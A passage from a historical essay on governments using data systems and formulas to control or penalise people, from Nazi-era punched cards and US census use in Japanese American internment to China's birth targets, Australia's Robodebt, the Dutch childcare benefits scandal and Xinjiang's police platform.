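The museum does describe one use inside the camp system, where from 1942 the headquarters of the concentration camps used Hollerith machines to track living prisoners and their skills, so that administrators could send tailors, for example, where they were most needed. This fits the arithmetic above, because officials allocating forced labour constantly had new questions about the same people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a study of AI systems, cites Germany's use of IBM technology to streamline the logistics of genocide as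 a classic example of technology serving anti-democratic rule. The example holds for camp labour, but it is misleading if taken to mean that machines found the victims.

### The Dutch register

The evidence that data was used as a weapon is stronger for the Netherlands, though less of it concerns machines. In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) describe how Dutch officials, before the war, built a population register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". It was meant to simplify municipal administration and support social research. By early 1941, under German occupation, J. L. Lentz, the head of the registration office, had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Roma. These registers and the accompanying identity cards helped the authorities seize people for deportation.

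In the Netherlands, 73% of Jews died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Black attributes the difference partly to the use of punched cards. Lentz was eager and efficient, while René Carmille, the army officer who ran the French statistical service, stalled. Black credits Carmille with making sure that nobody punched the column that would have identified Jews. If Black is right, an official in charge of the machines limited how they were used. Carmille did join the Resistance, and he died in Dachau in 1945. Seltzer and Anderson judge him more harshly, listing him among the officials whose proposals for new data-gathering exposed vulnerable people to further risk. They attribute this mainly to bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal.

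The gap between the two countries can't show how much the Dutch register mattered, because France also had registers and too much else differed. The Paris police compiled a large card index of Jews in 1940 and used it in their round-ups. France kept its own government at Vichy, which handed over foreign Jews readily but was more reluctant about French citizens. German troops did not occupy the south of France until November 1942, and people could try to cross into Spain or Switzerland. The Netherlands was small and flat, had no neutral neighbour, and was under a German civil administration in which the SS was strong. More than half of its Jews lived in Amsterdam.

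Seltzer and Anderson offer a better comparison from within the Netherlands. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, although they faced the same occupier and presumably had fewer friends to hide them. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registration. This isn't conclusive either, because people who had already fled the Nazis once were probably quicker to hide as well as slower to register. But it is fairly good evidence that being registered was dangerous, whether the register was kept on paper or on punched cards.

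### The US Census Bureau in 1942

The role of the machines is better documented in the United States. Two days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau issued the first of several special releases on people of Japanese ancestry, based on the 1940 census. Okamura's *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission that examined the internment decades later, quotes the War Department's report. According to that report, the bureau made a duplicate set of punched cards for all Japanese in the country shortly after war broke out. The army called the 1940 census its most important single source before the evacuation, and special tabulations from these cards became the basis of the general plan. The government eventually held some 120,000 people in camps, according to LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American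 Internment Possible*.

The tabulations contained no names, but Seltzer and Anderson explain why they were still dangerous by distinguishing three levels of detail. Macrodata are totals for large areas, microdata identify individuals, and mesodata are counts for areas so small that officials can act on them. Suppose a table shows 30 people of Japanese ancestry on one city block and none on the next five. Soldiers clearing the district don't need names, because they know which block to search and the neighbours can tell them who lives where. The bureau did supply maps with a count for each block.

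The law at the time barred any use of census information "to the detriment of the person or persons" it concerned. In 1980 the bureau's director, Vincent Barabba, argued that this clause protected identifiable individuals and did not cover totals for groups. Okamura replied that the totals alone had been enough to carry out a thoroughly detrimental plan, and that no court had accepted the bureau's reading. Okamura seems right about the purpose of the clause, and Barabba's reading was convenient for an agency whose business is publishing totals.

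The confidentiality of census records had depended heavily on the census director, William Lane Austin. *Discussion*, a 2006 article by Anderson and Seltzer, describes how the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed in 1939 to open individual records to investigators. Austin led the opposition, and the government dropped the bill. In early 1941 the administration forced him to retire. Within days of his appointment, the new director, J. C. Capt, began working to lift confidentiality, and he continued when bills stalled and when the budget director refused to help. Congress suspended confidentiality in March 1942. By then Capt had sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to the army's headquarters in San Francisco, where most of the planning was finished before the law changed.

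For decades the bureau said it had never released names. Then the two researchers found memos showing that in August 1943 it gave the Secret Service the names and locations of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, the release took only seven days, which led Seltzer to suspect that the bureau had done it before. The memos do not show releases for other parts of the country.

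The punched cards made the removal faster and more thorough once the government had decided on it. With them, the army also didn't need to ask thousands of local people for help, some of whom might have refused. But the cards did not cause the internment, which the commission later blamed on race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, said at the time that nobody had made the security case for it.

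### The Simulmatics Corporation

By the end of the 1950s, computers could do more than count old interview cards. In 1959 the New York advertising man Edward Greenfield founded the Simulmatics Corporation, which used the cards to simulate an electorate. Its leading scientists were Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, and the sociologist William McPhee. Its clients in the 1960 presidential election were Democrats.

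The company gathered the cards from more than sixty earlier opinion polls, with over 100,000 interviews. It sorted the respondents into 480 voter types by region, size of town, sex, race, religion, income or occupation, and party. One type was lower-income white Catholic women in big Eastern cities who were Democrats. The company also sorted the questions into 52 groups, such as civil rights or attitudes to a Catholic president, and made a table of how each voter type had answered on each issue. Researchers now try something similar with survey respondents simulated by language models, but the 1960 figures all came from interviews with real people.

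To answer a "what if" question, the programmers wrote a rule for how each type would react and added up the results for each state. If $w_i$ is the share of a state's voters who belong to type $i$, and $d_i$ is the share of that type who would vote Democratic, the Democratic share of the state is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{480} w_i d_i$$

The most important question in 1960 was what would happen if John F. Kennedy's Catholicism became the main issue. The rules moved Protestant Democrats who objected to a Catholic president away from Kennedy and moved some Catholic Republicans towards him. In an invented state, Protestant Democrats are 10% of voters, and 80% of them would normally vote Democratic. If a quarter of those defect, $d_i$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and Kennedy loses $0.10 \times 0.2$, or 2 points. Catholic Republicans are another 10% of voters, and 10% of them would normally vote Democratic.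 If a third of the others switch to Kennedy, $d_i$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and he gains 3 points. The issue gives him a net gain of one point in this state, but it would hurt him in a state with few Catholics.

In August 1960 the company reported to John F. Kennedy's campaign that he had already lost most of the votes he was going to lose to anti-Catholic feeling, and that he stood to gain by facing the issue openly. He did so in September, in a speech to Protestant ministers in Houston. Nobody has shown that the report led to the speech, and an experienced politician could have reached the same conclusion without a computer.

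Pool and Abelson published a test of the model in 1961. Across 32 states outside the South, the simulated results had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual vote, so the simulation accounted for about two-thirds ($0.82^2 \approx 0.67$) of the variation from state to state. This was impressive for data that were mostly years old. But the correlation measures only how well the simulation matched the differences between states, and it would still have been 0.82 if the model had put Kennedy five points higher in every state. Because the test could check only the campaign that took place, in which religion was an issue, it could not show how Kennedy would have done if he had kept quiet about it, which is what a campaign pays such a company to find out. He won the popular vote by about two-tenths of a point, so even an effect that was practically impossible to detect could have been decisive.

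In the mid-1960s Simulmatics opened an office in Saigon and studied the opinions of Vietnamese villagers for the Pentagon's research agency. The company had no archive of good polls to draw on, and many of the American researchers couldn't speak Vietnamese and worked through interpreters. Villagers also had reason to be careful, because a wrong answer could get them in trouble with the government or the guerrillas. This is the ruler's information problem, in which people who fear a ruler hide what they think, so the ruler's data mislead. A Catholic housewife in Boston risked nothing by telling a pollster that she disliked Nixon. The Pentagon became dissatisfied with the work, and the company went bankrupt in 1970.

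### Lepore's artificial state

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore told this story in *If Then* (2020). She treats Simulmatics as a failure in its own time and a forerunner of the companies that now collect data on people to predict and steer them. *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (Lepore, 2026) takes the argument much further. Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'* describes the artificial state as the digital communications infrastructure through which governments and companies automate public discourse and ultimately control it. Lepore follows the use of mechanised data in politics from the late 1950s to the present, when voters ask chatbots how to vote and campaigns use AI to write messages for narrow groups.

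The danger she describes is close to Wiener's first. She says that a handful of billionaires, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, steer the artificial state, though it appears to run by machine. Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026) reports that on a podcast in August 2026 she described public rule "not by the consent of people but by machines that are making decisions". She thinks that the artificial state is still under construction and that people can stop it. She also holds citizens partly responsible, because many post about politics but don't vote.

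Simulmatics is weak support for the claim about control. The company wanted to steer voters, but there is very little evidence that it did, and its successors' power would have to be shown separately. Simulmatics better supports a more modest claim of Lepore's, that campaigns have come to extract data from machines instead of talking to constituents. A party that buys a table of 480 voter types may feel less need to listen to voters, even if the table doesn't help it persuade them.

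The company's report to the Democrats in the spring of 1960 warned that the party was losing Black voters in northern cities and that a stronger position on civil rights would win votes. Black leaders had been saying so for years. If the party accepted this advice from a computer analysis after ignoring them, the analysis helped their cause, but the party still decided whose advice to accept.

### Project Cybersyn

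Chile's Project Cybersyn was an attempt to use computers to spread decisions among workers, the opposite of Dubarle's governing machine. Salvador Allende's socialist government, elected in 1970, was taking over factories faster than it could find people to run them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, wrote to ask for help from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. The historian Eden Medina tells the story in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

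Factories were to send a few figures a day by telex, such as output, stocks of raw material and absences. A computer in Santiago compared them with their usual range to detect signs of trouble. The project also included an economic simulator and a futuristic operations room with seven swivel chairs. Unusually, a warning went to the factory first, and the next level up was told only if the factory failed to solve the problem within an agreed time. This was feedback in Wiener's sense, with a delay to keep the ministry out of matters that people at the factory could settle. Beer also wanted workers to help model their own plants so that they would have a say in what the system measured.

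Medina found that workers had little part in the modelling, and that the engineers who visited the factories usually dealt with managers and technical staff. When truck owners went on strike against the government in October 1972, officials in Santiago used the telex network to learn which roads were open and which factories were short of supplies. They then directed the few trucks still running to where they were needed most. This helped Allende survive the strike, but the government had used the network for central command, though it was meant to give factories more freedom. Beer himself worried that his tools could become instruments of oppression if people separated them from his larger plan.

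So who owned the system seems to have mattered more than how it was designed. The delay on warnings did protect the factories, but it was a number in a program that the ministry controlled. If someone had changed it from a week to zero, officials in Santiago would have seen every spoiled batch on the day it happened, using the same telex machines and computer. The design would have protected workers better if somebody outside the ministry, such as a union, had been able to refuse that change.

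Cybersyn is a limited test because the system was never completed and lasted less than two years. After the coup of 11 September 1973, soldiers destroyed the operations room. The new military rulers had no use for the system because they planned to return much of the economy to private owners.

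## Birth targets and welfare debts set by formula, 1979 to 2025

In December 1979, the Chinese missile scientist Song Jian presented a model of his country's population that treated the number of children a woman has as a quantity for the state to set. The model gave families no discretion, whereas Chilean factories in Project Cybersyn, which a coup had ended six years earlier, had some time to fix a problem before anyone in Santiago heard about it. Song was an engineer, and his model matched Wiener's second danger, which was that rulers would govern by methods so rigid that an engineer might have designed them.

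In *Just One Child*, the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that between 1978 and 1980 a handful of aerospace engineers took over population policymaking and produced a strategy that treated people like missiles. Song was the most important of them. The UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a Soviet-trained specialist in cybernetics and a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. Qian wrote the textbook *Engineering Cybernetics*, which Song revised and extended in the 1970s, according to the state newspaper China Daily.

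In 1978 Song first visited the West, for a congress on automatic control in Helsinki. According to the writer Matt Ridley, who retells Greenhalgh's research, Song had a beer there with a Dutch professor, Geert Jan Olsder. Olsder told him about *The Limits to Growth*, a book from the Club of Rome, a think-tank, which forecast that growing population and shrinking resources would make civilisation collapse. Olsder had also co-written a paper that treated birth planning as a problem in control theory, so Song could take home a method as well as a reason for alarm.

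### The missile scientist's equations

The model starts with a count of people by age. Let $x_i(t)$ be the number of people aged $i$ in year $t$, and let $d_i$ be the share of them who die within a year. Everyone who survives is then a year older:

$$x_{i+1}(t+1) = (1-d_i)\,x_i(t)$$

Leaving migration aside, new people enter only by birth. In simplified form, the number of births in year $t$ is

$$B(t) = \beta(t)\sum_{i=15}^{49} h_i\,w_i(t)$$

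Here $w_i(t)$ is the number of women aged $i$, and $h_i$ is the share of a woman's childbearing that falls at that age, so the $h_i$ add up to 1. The fertility rate, $\beta$, is the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at that year's rates.

Demographers already used equations much like these. Song's contribution was to treat $\beta$ as the control variable, which in engineering is the quantity an operator adjusts to steer a system, such as the angle of a missile's fins.

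The effect of $\beta$ compounds over generations. Suppose there are 10 million women at every age from 20 to 29, and each of those ages accounts for a tenth of childbearing. Births are then 30 million a year if $\beta$ is 3 and 10 million if it is 1. Half of the babies are girls, and a generation later they have children at the same rate, which gives 45 million births a year in the first case and 5 million in the second. After another generation, the figures are 67.5 million and 2.5 million, so the ratio between them has grown from 3 to 27 with $\beta$ constant in each case.

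Song's team published projections for several rates. China had about 975 million people at the time, and Song took 2.3 as the current rate.

| Children per woman | Population in 2000 | Population in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.41 billion | 4.3 billion |
| 2.3 | 1.28 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 2.0 | 1.22 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 1.5 | 1.13 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 1.0 | 1.05 billion | 0.4 billion |

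The arithmetic is sound, but the figures for 2080 depend on each rate holding for about a century. Chinese fertility had just fallen from nearly six children per woman to fewer than three in about ten years, and there was no good reason to expect it to stop changing in 1979. The figure of 4.3 billion was therefore not a realistic forecast.

### From a projection to a rule

A projection only gives the population that would result from a given fertility rate. To turn it into a rule, somebody has to choose a target and assume that the state can set the rate by decree. Song and his colleagues used estimates of food, water and economic growth to propose an ideal population of 650 to 700 million in a century's time. Reaching it would require a fertility rate well below two children per woman.

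The government's own target in 1980 was much less ambitious, about 1.2 billion people in 2000. By Song's table, a rate of roughly 1.9 would meet it. A limit of two children per couple would have come very close, because some couples have one child or none. Liang Zhongtang, an economist from Shanxi province, argued for late births and two widely spaced children at the same meeting in December 1979 where Song's team presented its work. A planner could reply that rural couples would exceed any limit, so the state should set it lower than it needed. That may be true, but a planner who argues this concedes that $\beta$ isn't really a control variable.

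Deng Xiaoping had inherited a very poor country and needed to raise incomes per person to secure his legitimacy. According to Marketplace (2010), top leaders already trusted Song as a member of the defence establishment, and he "wowed" the audience at key meetings with computer projections. China's social scientists had few computers and had only recently been allowed to study population, so hardly anyone present could check his work. In September 1980 the Communist Party published an open letter that asked its members to have only one child, and officials soon applied the limit far more widely.

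Some scholars think this account gives Song too much credit. Liang later argued that leaders had settled on one child before Song's figures reached them. The dates largely support him. Officials were already promoting "one is best, two at most" in early 1979, and that June Chen Yun, one of the most senior leaders, said couples should be allowed only one child. The state had also spent the 1970s pressing people, sometimes by force, to marry later and have fewer children, and most of the fall in fertility happened in that decade.

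Song did not invent the one-child limit, but his projections plausibly helped settle an argument inside the government by making a near-universal limit look like the only scientific option and a two-child limit look reckless. It is hard to know how much difference this made, because leaders like Chen Yun might have prevailed without his projections.

China's one-child rule was rigid at first. Couples needed a permit before having a child, and the Party set birth quotas that local officials had to meet. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors performed more than 20 million sterilisations and about 14 million abortions. Rural resistance forced the government to partly relax the rule in 1984, and most provinces eventually let rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. The government replaced the policy with a two-child limit at the start of 2016.

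People also responded in ways that the model left out. Many parents wanted a son, and once ultrasound was available some aborted daughters, so the number of boys born for every 100 girls rose well above the natural figure of about 105. Village officials who feared punishment for missing a quota left births out of their reports, another example of the ruler's information problem. The 2000 census counted about 1.27 billion people, over the target and close to Song's projection for 2.3 children per woman. Fertility had stayed above two children per woman throughout the 1980s.

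### Robodebt and the invented debt

The Australian government's formula was much simpler than Song's. Australia pays income support every fortnight, and by law each payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Employers, however, report earnings to the tax office as a total for a longer period. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the two sets of figures and demanded money back under a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

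According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that the average was wrong, and it demanded repayment from anyone who failed to do so.

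Take a simplified case. Someone earns A\$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and draws a benefit of A\$550 a fortnight for the other 13. She reports every dollar correctly. Her pay for the year is A\$26,000, so averaging assigns A\$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A\$100, the formula cuts it by A\$450 a fortnight, and the invented debt is

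$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 5{,}850$$

She owes nothing. Another claimant, who actually earned A\$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while drawing the benefit for 13 fortnights, would owe exactly A\$5,850. The formula produces the same debt for both people because it discards the dates on which they were paid, which are the only difference between them.

The result also depended on how carefully the employer had reported the period of employment, because averaging often covered that period. If this woman's employer entered the correct 13 fortnights, her averaged pay would be A\$2,000 while she worked and zero afterwards, and she would have no debt, but if the employer put down the whole year, she would get a demand. According to an expert report summarised in Austaxpolicy, averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

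Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the claimant's agreement. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces parts of the Royal Commission's account of the change. Previously, a compliance officer would talk to the claimant, read the file and ask the employer for records. Under the new scheme, the tax figure was enough to raise a debt unless the claimant disproved it, and the department wanted as little human involvement on its side as possible. The department had previously reviewed about 20,000 files for each year. The scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments over three years, roughly fourteen times as many per year.

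Claimants had to find evidence up to five years old that nobody had told them to keep. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department itself had the power to demand payslips and bank statements. The department instead left this work to individuals, who had to ask former employers for help and could not compel an answer. A lawyer interviewed by the legal magazine LSJ said that many disadvantaged people would inevitably be unable to disprove a government claim.

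The department could add a 10% penalty if a person did not reply, which would raise the debt in the example to A\$6,435. If a person still on benefit did not arrange repayment within 28 days, the department withheld part of later payments. It could also take tax refunds and money from bank accounts, and computers generated most of the notices used to do this.

### What officials knew about Robodebt

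The results of the scheme's pilot were bad enough to justify stopping it. According to the Royal Commission, they implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averaging. The department went ahead anyway. Managers measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved, and their reports to the minister during 2016 left out their staff's concerns.

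In January 2017 a whistleblower inside the benefits agency listed five kinds of error in the system and said that officers were not allowed to check its results against evidence claimants had already supplied. An officer could therefore have the payslip that disproved a debt and still have to let the debt stand. The department publicly called the claims incorrect, although it had recognised the need for a manual check.

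The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's account of legal warnings given before the scheme began. In 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A document for ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. By March, the proposal that went to cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

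Several institutions could have stopped Robodebt later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined it in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The Royal Commission found that the two departments had deceived his office. A tribunal that heard individual appeals repeatedly rejected averaging. In Wiener's terms, these rulings were feedback, which the department ignored. Officials did not treat them as binding on other cases, and the tribunal did not routinely publish them, so one claimant could win while thousands of others received demands based on the same mistake.

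The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful. According to the Federal Court, it had unlawfully claimed at least A\$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of around A\$4,100 each, and collected about A\$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission gave slightly lower totals, with A\$746 million repaid and A\$1.751 billion written off. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and knew of several people who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for alleged debts.

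A first court settlement added about A\$112 million in 2021. Documents that the Royal Commission then made public led to a second settlement, which the government agreed to in 2025 and the court approved in June 2026. It provides up to A\$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. People the government took money from can choose a fixed A\$1,750 without further proof or ask for an individual assessment. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A\$2.4 billion. This overstates what the government paid, because it includes cancelled debts that nobody had repaid, but the scheme was meant to save A\$1.7 billion and clearly lost money.

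Few individuals have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because their most important admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

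### Dutch childcare benefits and the Amsterdam algorithm

The Dutch tax office pays many working parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims to check. The model, trained on past cases, scored each claim and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. Having a low income or lacking Dutch nationality could raise the score. The official was not told why a claim had scored high, which made the score very hard to disagree with.

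But the score only started an investigation. A repayment rule caused the ruinous debts. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the allowance covers 90% of it, and the parents must pay the remaining €1,000. They can document only €9,600 of the cost. A proportionate rule would reduce their allowance from €9,000 to €8,640 and ask for €360 back. The tax office often cancelled the whole allowance over a gap like this, which here would mean demanding €9,000. A small mistake or a lost receipt could therefore produce the same debt as complete fraud.

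Judges upheld this reading of the law for years. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court reversed this position and ruled that the tax office could take proportionality into account. Officials had told parents that the law gave them no power to soften the all-or-nothing rule, but the rule had been a matter of interpretation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, had written in a 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it.

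A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned the next month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom lost homes or jobs.

The algorithm was only part of this scandal. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators distrusted a particular childcare agency and stopped the benefits of all its clients, without needing a risk score. Better software would have spared some families a check, but an honest parent with a missing receipt would still have faced the same demand.

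Amsterdam's city government later built SlimmeCheck, a model that checked welfare applications for possible errors or fraud. It flagged applicants as suspect, and a caseworker then investigated them. Sania and colleagues, who compared six AI systems, report that in testing the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or who had non-Western nationalities. The developers reweighted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did not prove better than the caseworkers, and the city dismantled it.

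Sania and colleagues note that SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six systems they studied that officials formally dismantled after bias audits. The audits mattered, as did the city's willingness to let outsiders take part in the evaluation and to publish the pilot's results. Testing alone can't explain why officials stopped SlimmeCheck but not Robodebt, since the Robodebt pilot had also produced clear warning signs. Amsterdam's officials had promised less and remembered the recent Dutch benefits scandal. In Australia, the national budget included a figure for Robodebt's savings, and stopping would have meant telling ministers that the money wasn't there.

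### Error, thrift or control

In all three countries, officials pursued a target much narrower than the policy's purpose. Deng wanted people to be richer, but local officials were given birth quotas. Income support exists to help people who have no work, but Robodebt's managers counted completed reviews and savings. The Dutch tax office wanted to protect public money, but it went after people with incomplete paperwork. Each target suited a formula because it was easy to count, but the count left out the harm to families.

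Australia and the Netherlands also moved the burden of proof to the individual. This was less true of China, where a couple without a permit usually had nothing to prove. But in all three countries, a human check had failed or disappeared. Robodebt removed compliance officers from most cases. Dutch officials and Chinese village cadres remained but had little room to make exceptions, and cadres who made them risked their careers.

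A sceptic can object that none of this shows rulers using rigid methods to control people. On this view, Robodebt and the Dutch affair were expensive mistakes by governments that wanted to save money and catch fraud, and calling them control overstates how deliberate they were.

The claim about mistakes is the weaker half of the objection. A mistake might explain why Australia started averaging, but not why the government continued for more than two years after the faults had become public, or why officials misled the Ombudsman. A mistake doesn't fully explain the Dutch tax office's conduct either, because the office had a memo from its own lawyer.

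Cost-cutting is a much better explanation, and it is mostly correct for Robodebt, which was supposed to supply most of the savings in its budget package. But the government also wanted to change how people behaved and what they dared to say. Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the same package brought federal police officers into welfare enforcement. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for the department in 2017, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission judged an abuse of his power. None of this required the averaging formula, but the formula gave him hundreds of thousands of people to target.

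Wiener warned of leaders who "attempt to control their populations" by techniques "narrow and indifferent to human possibility", whether or not they were malicious or successful. China's birth limit clearly fits this warning, because control of the population was the declared aim and Song even gave the control variable a symbol. Robodebt and the Dutch repayment rule match the technique exactly but the aim only partly. They would match the aim fully if "control" meant any demand backed by force, but that definition would also include an ordinary tax bill.

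His remark about machines of flesh and blood fits the welfare cases better, because it concerns how an organisation uses its own people, whatever its motive. An officer who is not allowed to open a file and check a payslip is being used as a machine, even if the minister only wants to balance the budget.

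## Systems that flag people in Xinjiang, Moscow and Gaza, 2014 to 2026

A Robodebt demand could ruin people, but they stayed free and could appeal to a tribunal. Elsewhere, police have used rules just as simple to decide whom to lock up, and an army has reportedly used a statistical model to help decide whom to kill. These systems flag people as suspect or as targets for action. How much harm a flag does depends on who receives it and whether anyone can refuse to act on it.

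Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. After deadly riots there in 2009, officials concluded that the police had missed the warning signs. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports interviews with three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time. They described a plan to join the records of banks, railways and phone companies in one database, with information on suspicious people's relatives going back three generations. In 2014 bombers attacked the railway station in the regional capital hours after a visit by China's leader, Xi Jinping, who demanded a crackdown. Two years later CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it would build a program to predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour. It supplied a system called the Integrated Joint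 Operations Platform.

Much of the earlier police equipment was American. IBM, whose German subsidiary had supplied the census machines of 1933, licensed a Shanghai company to sell its i2 analysis software to Chinese police. Kang cites leaked emails and marketing posts as evidence that i2 was sold in Xinjiang, but IBM says it has no record of any sale to the police there.

### The police app and its rules

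The best evidence on the platform comes from the mobile app that officers use to communicate with it. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they could see what officers using the app were supposed to collect and investigate, but learned little about how the central system worked.

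Officers enter a person's details, such as height to the centimetre, blood type, political affiliation and the colour of the family car. The platform links these to the person's identity number. It also receives data from checkpoints, facial recognition cameras and devices that collect the identifying addresses of nearby phones. It monitors how much electricity each household uses and seems to draw on parcel delivery records.

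The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. They include unofficial imams, people back from abroad, and anyone who has given up a smartphone, seldom uses the front door or collects money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Officers also record whether a person uses any of 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp.

Much of the platform appeared to run on simple conditional rules. For example, if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, an officer must investigate the driver. Human Rights Watch could not tell how much the central system also used more advanced methods. Sania and colleagues write that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determined detentions. The app alone cannot prove this, but leaked documents also suggest it. In *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019), written in June 2017, the Party command in charge of the crackdown reported at least 4,122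 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times on the same identity card.

A clerk with a punched-card sorter could have applied that rule if someone had first put every account in Xinjiang on cards. The advanced technology was mostly used to collect the data, such as software that picked faces out of camera footage.

Administrators also graded people as high, medium or low risk, often on a 100-point scale. Kang reports deductions for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, and being Uyghur. If each deduction were ten points, a bearded 30-year-old Uyghur man would start at 70, and the beard would be the only one of the three factors he could change.

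### From a flag to a camp

When the platform flags someone, it assigns a local officer to investigate and report back. *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), from the same Party command, gives the results for four prefectures in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. They placed another 2,096 under surveillance and reported that 5,508 could not be detained for the time being.

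So officials locked up about two-thirds of the people on the list, and about 87% of those they could detain. This comes close to what The Irish Times' *China Cables* says, that officials judged almost everyone the system identified to deserve detention or internment.

Officials interned or detained about 92% of the people flagged in Hotan prefecture but only about 32% in Kezhou, although both places used the same platform. (The prefecture totals in the English translation add up to 200 more than the overall figure, which is far too few to explain the gap.) More of the people flagged in Kezhou may have moved away, or its officials may have been less zealous, but either way being flagged did not by itself determine whether a person was interned or detained.

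China's government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, and described the camps as vocational training centres for preventing terrorism. Those claims are difficult to reconcile with a separate leak. For *China* (2020), Human Rights Watch examined a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, in which Uyghurs abroad recognised the names of 18 close relatives. According to one entry, the platform had flagged a woman, Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When Human Rights Watch called the number, Ms. T's sister answered.

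The Aksu list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of the detentions, and it contains no allegation that any of those people committed, supported or plotted violence. Most were on the list because a relative had downloaded or shared forbidden material or was in detention. Other entries cite a trip to another city, repeatedly switching off a phone or, in one man's case, having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s.

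The Xinjiang government told Kang that it does not target any particular ethnicity, and most of the behaviour in the app is unrelated to ethnicity or religion. But Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu list is Uyghur, although about a fifth of the people in that area are not. If officials had applied neutral rules evenly, roughly 400 of the 2,000 detainees would probably have come from other groups. It is unclear from the list whether the flags were biased or officials spared people from other groups who were flagged.

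Officials also reversed the burden of proof, as Robodebt's managers did. In *IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), the Party command ordered local authorities to put people in "concentrated training" if they could not yet rule out suspicion against them. An old payslip could disprove a Robodebt demand, but it is hard to think of a document that would prove a person loyal. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest, but neither seems to have had a part in these detentions. Police and other officials decided whom to detain, and detainees had no lawyer or trial.

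### The officials inside the machine

One local official told Human Rights Watch in mid-2019 that officers at first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos or taken part in riots. Then, the official said, every area received a quota for arrests, and officers began to pick people up at random, such as drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accuse them of extremism. By that point the quota mattered more than the platform. A ruler can impose an arrest quota without a computer, and this one is a very clear case of Wiener's second danger.

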